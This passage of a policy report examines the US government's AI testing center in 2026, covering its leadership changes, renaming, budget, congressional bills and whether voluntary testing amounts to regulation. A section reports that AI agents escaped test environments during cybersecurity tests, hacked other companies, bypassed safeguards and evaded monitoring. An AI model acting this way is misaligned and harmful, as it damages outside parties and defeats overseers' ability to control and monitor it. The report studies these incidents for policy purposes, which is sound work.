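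Lawmakers from both parties objected. Senator Budd, a Republican, supported a role for the NSA but asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let the center publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the center's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, raised a narrower complaint. Under the AI Action Plan, the center was supposed to publish, as appropriate, evaluations of how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. Khanna cited reports that the center had dropped these evaluations from its latest assessments. The GLM-5.2 assessment is consistent with those reports. It covers only capabilities, security and safeguards, whereas the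 first DeepSeek report had measured how often models repeated the party's narratives. This has little to do with hacking, but it suggests that the reports still being published had also become narrower.

### Another director leaves

On July 20 the Commerce Department confirmed that Chris Fall was resigning, three months after he replaced Collin Burns (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The department gave no reason. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) mentions a report that the job was always meant to be temporary. Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the White House's removal of both men, but the evidence that the White House removed Burns is much stronger than the evidence that it removed Fall.

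Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the center's acting director, and he still held both jobs in November. According to Financial Express (2026), he had been dean of engineering at Purdue University before joining the Commerce Department. Raman has the advantage of already running the agency that houses the center. But he also has a measurement laboratory to manage, and a temporary head is probably in a weak position to argue with the White House about what the center may publish.

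That month the White House also announced Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, but did not name the center among the agencies involved.

### AI agents that broke into other companies

Also in July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments during cybersecurity tests and hacked into other companies' systems. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* reports that Anthropic's agents got into the systems of three companies. In August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI to ask how it monitors agents during tests, citing an earlier Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some tests.

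In an August 3 letter on the U.S. Senate (2026) website, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators stressed that nobody had instructed OpenAI's models to attack the outside network. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the breach, they wrote, because the American model's refusals, a safeguard meant to stop attackers, made it of little use for that work.

The number of incidents under examination had grown by October, when Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, that figure includes cases in which models escaped test environments, bypassed safeguards, evaded monitoring or took "other unexpected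 actions". Most of the incidents may therefore have been much less serious than a break-in at another company.

These incidents exposed two gaps in the government's approach to testing. Cyber capability evaluations measure what a model can do when told to attack, and a high score is little help in predicting whether it would attack uninstructed. Testing under the June order also comes too late, because its 30-day window opens shortly before a developer shares a model with trusted partners. These models did their damage during their developers' own tests, when a release might still have been months away.

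The developers also decide who investigates. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in September that his organization had studied the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation. CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that such outside researchers can publish some findings, including those on potentially catastrophic risks, but nondisclosure agreements keep them from discussing the rest. Painter also said that other AI systems now do much of the monitoring of AI agents, because the agents are too numerous and fast for people to supervise.

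### The September accord

Trump responded to the reports of runaway agents by asking the companies for "tremendous self-policing". This led to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of six companies signed on September 29. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that the companies promised controls covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unauthorized access to technical systems, as had happened at Hugging Face.

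Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and the audit reports go to a committee of the company's board. A board that takes them seriously could delay a dangerous model faster than any federal agency, but the public might not learn what the auditors found. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the center test its models, did not sign the accord, although its chief executive attended the White House lunch that day.

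ABC News noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance. Outsiders can at least check whether the signers meet the deadlines they accepted on December 3 for internal teams and auditors.

### A new name and new supervisors

The center's present name comes from an order that Trump signed on the day of the accord. The order requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. Trump's stated reason in the order was that the old term no longer fits systems that "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" (quoted in Yadav, *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*). It is unclear exactly when the center changed its name, but Reuters was using the new one by October 12.

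The order's definition of "superintelligence", quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence, which means any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. Even a spam filter would qualify, whereas researchers usually reserve the word for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. The center's published duties also stayed the same. NIST still lists voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations, much as Lutnick did in June 2025, with "SI" where he had written "AI".

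Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing *The Information*, reported on October 12 that three senior officials from the center would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

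Lutnick had already invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job, according to a Commerce Department official. That would explain why Cairncross, who does not work for the Commerce Department, was giving the center instructions in June.

Critics fear that the White House could politicize decisions about hacking or biological weapons, and that someone could soften the center's findings to please the AI industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. But the White House had already pushed out a director, reportedly because of his former employer, and had the May announcement removed. Cairncross also helped impose the publication halt. While it lasts, outsiders could not easily tell if someone had changed a result.

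Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. The center's tests of Anthropic's model had little apparent effect on the export-control decision in June. If its staff reported directly to Cairncross, who took part in the discussions about it, their results would at least be harder to overlook.

The White House now has other advisers on these questions besides the center. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Clayton also leads the new Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days, until early 2027, to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's work includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks.

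### Budget and staff

Published comparisons of the center's budget with UK AISI's differ mainly because Transformer includes a federal loan that ABC News leaves out. ABC News puts the center's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. Transformer adds a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the center to about $15 million this year. It reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much, which implies a little under $90 million.

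UK AISI also has more than three times the center's staff. The gap matters most for the slow parts of testing, such as expert red-teaming and building private benchmarks, since running an existing benchmark on a new model takes few people. The center has a strong reputation for talent, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. But the center has lost experienced people, and each departure has a larger effect because it is small.

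Kratsios told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress would have to provide any money the White House requests.

### What Congress has proposed

Members of Congress have made two kinds of proposal, and they are easy to confuse because many involve the center. Some would give the government more capacity to test models. Others would oblige developers to do something. The main proposals concerning the center are:

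| Proposal | What the center would get | New duty for developers | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | A basis in law, up to $20 million a year | None | Approved by a House committee, June 25 |
| Great American AI Act | A basis in law, $100 million a year | Risk plans, incident reports, a licensed auditor | Discussion draft, June |
| Cantwell and Rounds's October letter | A larger budget, a lead role on standards, more testing | None | Request to the White House |

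The AI Security and Innovation Act, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has advanced furthest. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved it unanimously. The bill would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation and establish it in law, so that a later administration could not abolish it without Congress. It would authorize up to $20 million a year for 2027 through 2032, which Congress would still have to appropriate. Even the full amount would be only about a third more than the center has this year.

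Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which he then withdrew. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center may hire. Transformer attributes the $20 million limit to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a level set by the appropriations committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the center could do similar work "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

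The bill would also commission a study of whether to move the center out of NIST and give it more powers. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with warning about a profitable product. Moving the center would not by itself place any obligation on developers.

Obernolte's other proposal, drafted with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would do so. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, the draft Great American AI Act would require large frontier developers to write and carry out risk management plans before they release new models, and to report critical safety incidents to the center. Developers would also need a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow its recommendations. Under such a law, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have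 had to report their agents' break-ins to the center.

In exchange, the draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Most Democrats considered this too broad, and as of July it had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Supporters tried to pass parts of the draft separately. The part that advanced in June covered the center's status and budget but not the duties for developers.

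Cantwell and Rounds wrote to Clayton and Kratsios on October 13, asking for the center to lead work on "technically grounded and measurable standards", including standards for keeping agents from escaping test environments. They also wanted the center, the Energy Department and its national laboratories to test models for hacking ability and escape attempts, with universities and private evaluators also taking part. NIST's standards are voluntary, so a company could ignore them unless Congress or a regulator made them compulsory, though CyberScoop described the senators as seeking new regulation.

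Cantwell had sounded tougher at a Senate hearing in July, shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, when she argued against letting companies certify their own models, according to EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University agreed, saying that no other field accepts "paperwork being the response" to serious dangers to national security. The October letter, which needed a Republican's signature, asked for government testing but not for a law requiring companies to submit to it.

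The two senators wrote to Clayton again in November. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months, while AI helps attackers exploit flaws faster than that. This time they asked for better defensive tools and security standards for AI agents. Both requests concern the time after someone has found a flaw, which testing models before release cannot shorten.

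The bills that would bind developers most directly give the center no clear role. The House bill introduced in November would require developers to submit models for a 30-day NSA review. Another bill, which had not advanced by August, would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. In August, Trump said lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". Any of these bills would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

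## Does testing without a binding threshold amount to regulation?

None of the bills on testing AI models had become law by early December 2026, so no federal statute required developers to submit models for hacking tests. Whether the government was regulating these models anyway depends partly on what "regulation" means. The term has a narrow meaning in American administrative law and a much wider one among scholars who study how governments influence companies.

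### Two meanings of regulation

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 defines a "rule" as an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that carries out, interprets or prescribes law or policy. This broad definition includes guidance that nobody has to follow. What people usually call regulations are a smaller group, known to lawyers as legislative rules. An agency can issue one only if Congress has given it the power, and it usually has to publish a draft and consider public comments first. Anyone who breaks a legislative rule faces legal penalties.

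Agencies sometimes treat nonbinding guidance as a rule, and courts can disregard the label. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration set "action levels" for contaminants in food, such as aflatoxin, a poison from mold that grows on corn. The agency said the levels did not bind it, but in *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court in Washington found that the agency treated them as binding and so should have asked for public comment. Like a cyber threshold, each level was a measurable limit that a product could exceed. A threshold can therefore become a rule, even if no one calls it one, when officials treat it as decisive.

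The British legal scholar Julia Black defines regulation much more broadly, as a sustained and focused attempt to change how others behave, according to defined standards or purposes. Under this definition, a regulator may set standards, gather information or modify behavior without a statute. Writers on "soft law" study one part of such regulation, the expectations that governments create but cannot directly enforce, such as voluntary standards and codes of conduct.

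Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, has written about informal threats, in which an official warns a company by letter, in a meeting or through the press. He thinks they can be better than formal rules while an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, but are much harder to justify in a settled industry. Courts have mostly examined informal pressure in cases about speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court asked whether an official's words, taken in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action. The same question is worth asking about a request to hold back an AI model.

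### Four cases compared

In the narrow legal sense, a threshold binds a developer if a defined trigger creates a duty and breaching that duty has a consequence. The table applies this test to the government's main steps since 2024.

| Case | Trigger | Duty on the developer | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan's tests, July 2025 | None | None | None |
| Testing agreements, 2024 to 2026 | None made public | A promise of access, not legally binding in 2024 | None made public |
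| Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026 | A classified level of hacking ability | None | None in the order |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 12, 2026 | None made public | Get a license before any foreign national uses either model | Civil and criminal penalties |

The White House's Action Plan gave tasks to agencies and asked nothing of companies. AGORA's summary of the plan begins with the removal of regulations, so the White House presumably did not consider the tests a new regulation. The testing agreements came closer to imposing a duty, because each company promised something. The center had renegotiated its older agreements by May 2026 but did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promises have become firmer.

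President Trump's order sets a trigger but attaches no duty to it, and he had limited room to add one. An article in Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress. A developer would probably also struggle to challenge a designation under the order in court, because it changes nobody's legal rights.

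Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter is the only one of the four that most lawyers would call binding. It came with no published level of hacking ability at which another company could expect the same treatment. An official later told reporters that the bar was the level of Anthropic's Mythos model, but gave no way to measure it. The government has also issued a threshold that imposes no duty, but it has not yet attached a binding duty to a public threshold.

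### What a developer can refuse

CAISI's testing is arguably not regulation, because a developer need not submit a model, act on a finding or delay a release. Regulation exists mainly for companies that would otherwise behave badly, and a voluntary scheme is weakest against them.

Events in June 2026 support this view better than any legal text. Officials who wanted Fable 5 withdrawn could not use the executive order Trump had signed ten days earlier, so they turned to an export statute instead. The testing framework that agencies later finished under the order is also voluntary.

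Companies' cooperation does not prove that they feel compelled, because a company can value a test and still be free to skip it. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to the center's tests in 2024, when nobody was threatening them, and got expert help in return. For example, the center's testers found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent sessions before the flaw harmed OpenAI's customers.

### What stands behind the request

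The opposing argument is that the freedom to refuse means little if refusing is dangerous. On June 26, the day OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created an involuntary system of preapproval, citing the GPT-5.6 restrictions and the withdrawal of Fable 5 as proof. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the August framework "voluntary" in name only. The first think tank leans right and the second leans left, so the criticism is not simply partisan.

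OpenAI's own behavior is better evidence. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) reports that the company limited GPT-5.6 to organizations vetted by the government, under pressure from the administration, while saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". A company that gives up sales to follow a procedure it dislikes is probably not acting entirely freely. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the review "a very productive process" the day after the company announced a wide release. But OpenAI would need the same officials' goodwill for its next model, so his praise is weak evidence of whether it could have refused.

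Three kinds of pressure stand behind the government's requests:

- **Export controls.** Anthropic lost two products overnight in June, and any company with foreign customers or staff could face a similar letter.
- **Federal contracts.** After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, the government banned the company across all agencies.
- **Public blame.** If a developer skipped the review and a criminal then used its model against a hospital, the developer would have to explain that choice to Congress, its customers and perhaps a jury.

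By Black's definition, the system is regulation because the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a standard, testers gather information, and at least one company has changed a release. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* gives the system too much credit when it says that within a few weeks the government had used the "voluntary" system to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. In June the system had no finished framework and no publicly known benchmark, and officials acted on Anthropic's models after a tip from Amazon.

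The government was therefore regulating, in the wide sense, but not through testing. No public evidence connects its decisions in June to a test score. A company trying to predict the government's next move would have learned more from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's opinions than from the center's results.

The claim that developers are compelled to comply is also untested. No developer has publicly refused a request under the August framework, so nobody outside the government knows whether officials would punish a refusal.

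### Power without the usual safeguards

Some critics care more about procedure than about whether the testing is called regulation. A company subject to an ordinary federal rule gets notice of it, reasons for decisions and a way to appeal. Under the 2026 arrangements, a company can face much of the same pressure without these protections.

AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) makes this case in the most detail in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. De Mooy accepts that security review before release is reasonable, since governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses, but objects to review that rests on officials' discretion and considers export rules a better model. For decades the government has published thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption keys, so that companies could look up whether they needed a license while its assessment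 methods stayed secret. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of hacking ability that lead to review and keep the test tasks classified.

De Mooy also wants a fixed time limit, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Each review would end in one of five outcomes, from "proceed" to a restriction under a named law, with written reasons and a right of appeal to a different authority. The government would also publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. These measures would not reveal any test tasks. Because the August framework is unpublished, outsiders do not know how many of them the government already follows.

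Companies had few of these protections in June. By Anthropic's account, officials gave no details about the threat in their first call. Administrative law was also little help, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export control act from the usual public comment requirements and the usual form of court review. A company can still argue that an official exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. An Anthropic customer sued on the first ground but dropped the case before a judge ruled.

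The channels were also informal. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about Fable 5 to Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large American banks planned to use it. A small security firm with the same finding but no cabinet contact might have had no effect. Axios quotes Adam Gleave, who heads the research firm FAR.AI, as saying things felt "very ad hoc". Another Axios article describes the company-by-company decisions as a "shadow AI policy".

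The James Madison Institute worries about what officials could demand once they can hold up a company's revenue. A government that starts by asking to see a model's hacking skills could later ask for concessions on what the model may say. There is no public sign that reviewers have made such a demand. But the idea is plausible, because the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has drafted contract terms that would let the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

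One argument for the informal approach is speed. Amazon's report called for a decision within days, and writing a formal rule usually takes many months. Wu's argument for agency threats applies well here because the technology was new and the facts were in dispute, but it justifies an emergency letter much better than it justifies a lasting system. Officials could have acted quickly in June and still published criteria and set up an appeal process by December.

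### How a voluntary test gains force

The courts, government purchasing or an act of Congress may also make the present arrangement more binding without a new decision by the White House.

Lawyers at Ropes & Gray expect voluntary frameworks to become "de facto standards of care" once most of an industry joins them. The standard of care is the caution the law requires of a reasonable person or company in the same position. Someone who causes harm by falling short of it can owe damages.

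Suppose a ransomware gang uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital sues the developer and shows that the developer skipped the 30-day review, although every other leading company had submitted similar models. No law required the review, but a jury could treat the industry's practice as evidence of reasonable care. Courts can also find that a whole industry is careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug companies supplied them.

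The hospital would still have a hard case, since it would need to show that the model made the attack possible, that the developer should pay for what a criminal did, and that the review would have caught the weakness. The last is the hardest to prove while the framework is secret, because the hospital cannot find out what reviewers check. Secrecy therefore slows the hardening that Ropes & Gray expects.

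Federal purchasing can work faster. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) announced a partnership with the center to evaluate models for USAi, a platform where agencies try out AI tools. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the center would help choose benchmarks, interpret the results and run tests in real federal work, and that the two agencies planned checklists for others to adopt. GSA was separately circulating a draft contract clause that would give the government rights to evaluate a vendor's system for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government".

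A contract supplies some parts of a binding rule that the center lacks, because the vendor agrees to a duty and can lose the sale if it refuses a test. But the duty applies only to government sales, so a company could fail the test and still release the model to everyone else. The listed factors do not mention hacking, though the last, open-ended one could include it. The agency did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it would score models or whether it would publish the results.

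The leverage also varies with the size of the company. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November, in the largest initial public offering on record, even though the government had banned it. A smaller company that sells mainly to agencies would find it much harder to refuse. Purchasing terms can also spread beyond government, because it is often cheaper to build one version of a product. Ropes & Gray cites California's certification of AI vendors as a standard that may set wider market expectations.

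Only a statute can turn the voluntary tests into a general duty. It would also last longer than an executive order, which a later president can revoke, as Trump revoked Biden's. DLA Piper's *"Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" Executive Order* (2026) notes that this has prompted calls for Congress to write expectations for the industry into law. Even the White House accord that six companies signed in September says it may eventually make sense to codify its measures, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

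The draft Great American AI Act shows what such a law might contain. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would fine large developers up to $1 million per violation per day. It defines catastrophic risk to include a cyberattack, carried out with a model's help, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. These developers would have to publish a safety plan and submit to audits of their compliance with it, so each company would still decide how much hacking ability is too much.

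The Frontier Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte and others introduced in July, would go further. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying. The bill has a trigger, a duty and a consequence, but the trigger is an official's judgment about danger rather than a measured level of hacking ability.

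The November elections made some legislation more likely. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, and notes that members of both parties support mandatory rules. It also warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

### The case for a binding cyber threshold

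The most prominent recent proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks Congress for risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, government agencies or the organizations they license would carry out "rigorous, mandatory testing", and the law would stop companies from training or releasing a model above a set level of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

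Because of that condition, such a law would not ban a model simply for being good at hacking. A developer whose model could take over a small corporate network might have to show, for example, that its filters had withstood expert attack for a set number of hours and that thieves could not easily copy the model's weights. A developer with a more capable model would have to show more. This avoids much of the difficulty of blocking a release because of a capability score alone.

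A binding threshold would treat similar models alike. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both faced a published rule in 2026, the public's protection would have depended less on which company built a model and whether officials were annoyed with that company.

A law would also help companies that want to be careful but fear falling behind, because if every developer had to wait, a careful one would lose nothing to its rivals. Alongside the proposal, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks, until January. He called this a "substantial" concession because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

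David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, rejects this reasoning. In a September post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI hold a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. He added that they have a selfish reason to do so, since they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. Anthropic's delay shows that Sacks is right that a frontier company can slow down, at least for a few weeks. But Anthropic can't bind its competitors, and it can easily drop a promise to itself when the commercial stakes rise.

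Liability is useful alongside a threshold but is a poor substitute for one, because a lawsuit comes after the damage and victims of hacking often cannot find out who attacked them or which tools the attacker used. Amodei wants both liability and a threshold. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, which quotes Amodei at length, his proposal would leave existing liability in place, and complying with the new rules would not by itself exempt a company from it.

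### Cost, delay, capture and measurement

Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers do not. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost 1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and half for one that takes in $10 million.

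Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's June proposal would cover only developers that trained a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and also met a financial test, such as more than $500 million in AI revenue. The draft Great American AI Act has a similar revenue floor. But the exemption leaves a gap for hacking in particular, because a small company could release a dangerous open-weight model that attackers could then use. A rule about hacking ability would ideally apply to any model above the hacking threshold, with the government paying for the tests of small developers.

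Foreign developers are a larger gap. Gleave told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." The center estimated that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 was about four months behind American systems at hacking. If that lag continued, a 90-day wait would use up three of the four months in which only American companies had a given skill. The wait would still be worthwhile if defenders used the model during that time to find and repair flaws, but would do little good if they didn't have access.

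The length of a delay depends on whether the testers can keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory tests by the center before release. The center could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the center missed a deadline. The paper concludes that such a requirement would bind developers only to the extent that the center had the capacity to do the testing. De Mooy, by contrast, sees release at the deadline as a protection against endless review. Both have a point, and their views conflict less if the center has enough staff. The institute counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released six major models a year and each review took 30 days, the center would have about 2.5 reviews under way at any time (5 × 6 × 30 ÷ 365), which a unit somewhat larger than the present one could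 manage.

Regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, is a more serious worry. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. It also questions the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei had named in an earlier essay, because some of Anthropic's investors fund AI safety groups. In December, Sacks also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

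Trump has made nearly the opposite criticism, writing in September that strongly enforced regulation would drive the AI companies that were asking for it "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The rules could protect the leading companies or ruin them, depending on the details, but they are unlikely to do both. Capture is a real danger if companies choose and pay their own evaluators, and a smaller one if government staff run the tests and publish the criteria. The current arrangement is also open to capture, because officials previewed secret rules to a few large companies, as Stan reported. The history of the airline board therefore supports open criteria and independent testers more than it supports leaving things as they are.

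Different legal duties need different amounts of certainty, which partly answers the objection that hacking tests are too imprecise to carry a legal penalty. The objection does hold for a single score near a threshold. Training computation is good enough to decide who must submit a model, though De Mooy notes that it is a crude guide to danger because developers can stay under a computing limit or improve a model cheaply after training. An order to add safeguards or delay a release would need stronger evidence, including expert testing, and written reasons that the developer could contest. Blocking a release altogether would need the strongest evidence.

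The law would also have to let testers replace outdated benchmarks quickly. Congress could exempt changes to the test tasks from the slow public comment process while keeping the right to an explanation and an appeal for each decision about a model. The exemption would give the public less say over the tests, but it would be easier to defend if an independent laboratory checked the new tasks.

Even a well-designed test can fail if companies treat it as paperwork. The AI commentator thezvi supports Amodei's proposals but doubts that required reports and tests would have "teeth", noting that the major labs already test their models before release. A company could game a risk report without breaking any rule. This is a reason for the law to require results as well as tests. For example, it could bar a company from selling a model until it has fixed a weakness that testers found.
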